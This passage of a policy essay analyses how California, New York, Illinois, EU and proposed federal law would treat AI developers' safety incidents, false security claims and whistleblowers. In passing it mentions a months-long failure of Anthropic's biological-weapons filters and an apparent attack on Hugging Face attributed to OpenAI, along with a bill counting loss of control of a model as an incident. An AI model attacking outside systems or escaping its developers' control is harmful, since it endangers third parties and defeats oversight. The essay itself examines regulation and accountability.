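| SB 53, summary on internal use | Yes | Possibly, by about the end of July, and in confidence |
| New York and Illinois, incident report | No | No, even if in force |
| EU code, incident report | Yes | Probably not, without serious harm or a breach |
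| EU code, update to the report on the model | Yes | Quite possibly, and in confidence |

The summary on internal use may apply because SB 53 does not count a model as "deployed" when a company gives third parties access mainly to develop or evaluate it. Much of what data-labelling contractors do fits that description, so their use was arguably internal. If Anthropic reassessed the catastrophic risk from that use, a summary of the assessment belonged in its next regular submission to the state.

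Signatories to the EU code send the AI Office a report on each model, and must update it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from biological and chemical weapons after the failure, which suggests that its earlier case had been weakened. The company is the first to judge whether that weakening was material.

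SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. If Anthropic's framework had promised to filter everyone's requests about biological weapons, the failure could have been a violation from January to April, whether or not Anthropic knew about it. The attorney general would have had a much weaker case if the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards".

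So no American law clearly required Anthropic to tell anyone about its longest known safety failure, and none required it to tell the public. Any reports that might have been required would have been confidential. Legislators could cover cases like this by adding a category of reportable incident for major safeguards that fail for more than, say, a week, whether or not anyone is hurt. Pilots similarly report near misses as well as crashes.

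### The price of a false claim

SB 53 forbids developers to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. New York and Illinois have copied the ban. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects a company that publishes quickly and gets something wrong. This exception would probably have covered Anthropic's statement in July that it had found three incidents, although it later found a fourth.

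Fines make a false claim more expensive, and so give readers more reason to believe a true one. If a false claim is worth *G* to a company, the chance of the state proving it false is *q*, and the fine is *F*, the claim pays whenever

*G* > *q* × *F*.

If a lie has a 10 per cent chance of being proved, California's maximum fine of $1 million leaves any lie worth more than $100,000 profitable on average, and a single large customer could be worth far more than that. The European Commission can also fine a company that gives it misleading information. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, so a lie would have to be worth more than €30 million to be profitable. Customer lawsuits and lost reputation add to these costs, but California's fine alone is too small to deter a company of this size.

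Companies can also reduce *q* by being vague. An investigator could disprove the claim "a second employee approves every request for access to weights" with one log entry, but "we maintain robust access controls" is nearly impossible to disprove. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer the vaguer statement, though it tells a customer almost nothing.

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed before the attack became public in December 2020. The SEC relied partly on a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which told customers that SolarWinds enforced good password practices and limited employees' access to what they needed. The SEC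 cited internal documents describing serious failures in both.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He let the SEC pursue its fraud claim over the Security Statement, because the statement contained specific assertions that evidence could contradict. But he ruled that SolarWinds' press releases and blog posts about its commitment to security were too general for investors to rely on. He also found that the company had adequately warned investors that hackers might get into its systems. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent, and neither SolarWinds nor Brown paid a penalty.

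The ruling gives companies a reason to prefer empty phrases to specific ones. It also suggests that admitting a limit is legally fairly safe. "We cannot stop state hackers" is hard to attack as a false boast, but each of the ten controls Anthropic lists is a factual claim that someone might disprove. Anthropic probably helps itself by marking where it redacted caveats on six of them, because readers can at least see that a qualification exists.

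Consumer-protection law also covers false security claims, whether or not they involve catastrophic risk. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission accused the video-call company Zoom of telling users that their meetings had end-to-end encryption, which would keep even Zoom from listening, when most did not. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but agreed to run a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. A similar settlement with an AI developer could be more useful than a fine, because it would give an independent assessor a legal right to examine the developer's security.

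### The case against OpenAI

On 15 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, California Attorney General, 2026). An accusation of misleading the public could fall under SB 53 or under California's older consumer-protection laws, which let the state seek penalties for each violation and apply regardless of the size of any catastrophe.

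Like the subscribers' suit over a slowdown, the case could discourage candour, because most of what the public knows about the warning signs OpenAI missed comes from the company's own August report. But the attorney general would probably have investigated an attack on another company even without that report, and courts can treat concealment more harshly than an honest account of a mistake.

A lawsuit also lets the state demand OpenAI's internal messages and question its staff under oath, in the phase called discovery. No voluntary review of OpenAI has had these powers, including the visit by outside researchers after the Hugging Face attack. If the case goes to trial, much of what the state finds could become public, though OpenAI can ask the judge to seal anything that would help an attacker. A settlement might keep nearly all of it private.

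### Employees who report a danger

Officials depend partly on developers' staff to tell them about weaknesses they wouldn't otherwise know to ask about. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem, but not to journalists.

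If an employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard helps employees because a company can nearly always find some other fault with a person it wants to remove. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them each month on the company's response, and show the reports to directors every quarter.

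SB 53 gives whistleblower rights only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices an unprotected copy of the weights may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but a weakness can be dangerous without breaking any law. The contractors who used Anthropic's models with the filters off were better placed than almost anyone to notice the failure, but SB 53 may not cover most of them because they worked for other companies.

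Illinois has similar protections. New York's RAISE Act has none, so employees there must rely on the state's general law. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

### Washington and the states

President Donald Trump has tried to limit state AI laws since December 2025, when he signed an executive order that relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption, the replacement of state law by federal law (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Congress can pre-empt state laws, and a bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed to do so for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes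 three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026).

That draft became the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with four colleagues. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model, even if no one is injured. A theft of weights would therefore count on the day it happened. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would very probably count too, but Anthropic's filter failure still would not.

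The bill would cover developers that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. This would include a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which would fall below the states' revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Covered developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they followed their frameworks.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also face assessments by "independent verification organisations" licensed by the Commerce Department. These verifiers would judge whether the developer's protections were adequate, not just whether it had kept its promises. They would have to show that they were independent of the industry and disclose their funders. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified were inadequately protected, unless it had identified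 the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored.

The threat of losing a licence gives verifiers a strong reason to record every fault they find, but it might also lead them to bury serious faults in a long list of trivial ones. The standard they would apply is harder to defend. The bill defines protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could accept poor security for a model expected to produce large medical advances. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about how large those advances would be.

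Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill, arguing that the public learned of July's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification. The argument is stronger for Anthropic's three incidents than for OpenAI's, which Hugging Face had already made public. A verifier also might not have found the faulty test environments, which belonged to an outside contractor.

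Industry critics attacked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, while a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little. Sponsors quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte prefer one national standard to fifty different ones. The bill would override state laws on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but not their consumer-protection laws, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. If it passed, California could still sue a developer for deceiving the public but might no longer receive incident reports.

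LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, though they think a federal standard is possible. Developers will therefore probably start 2027 with reporting duties in three states and the EU, but no federal duty to report the theft of a model.
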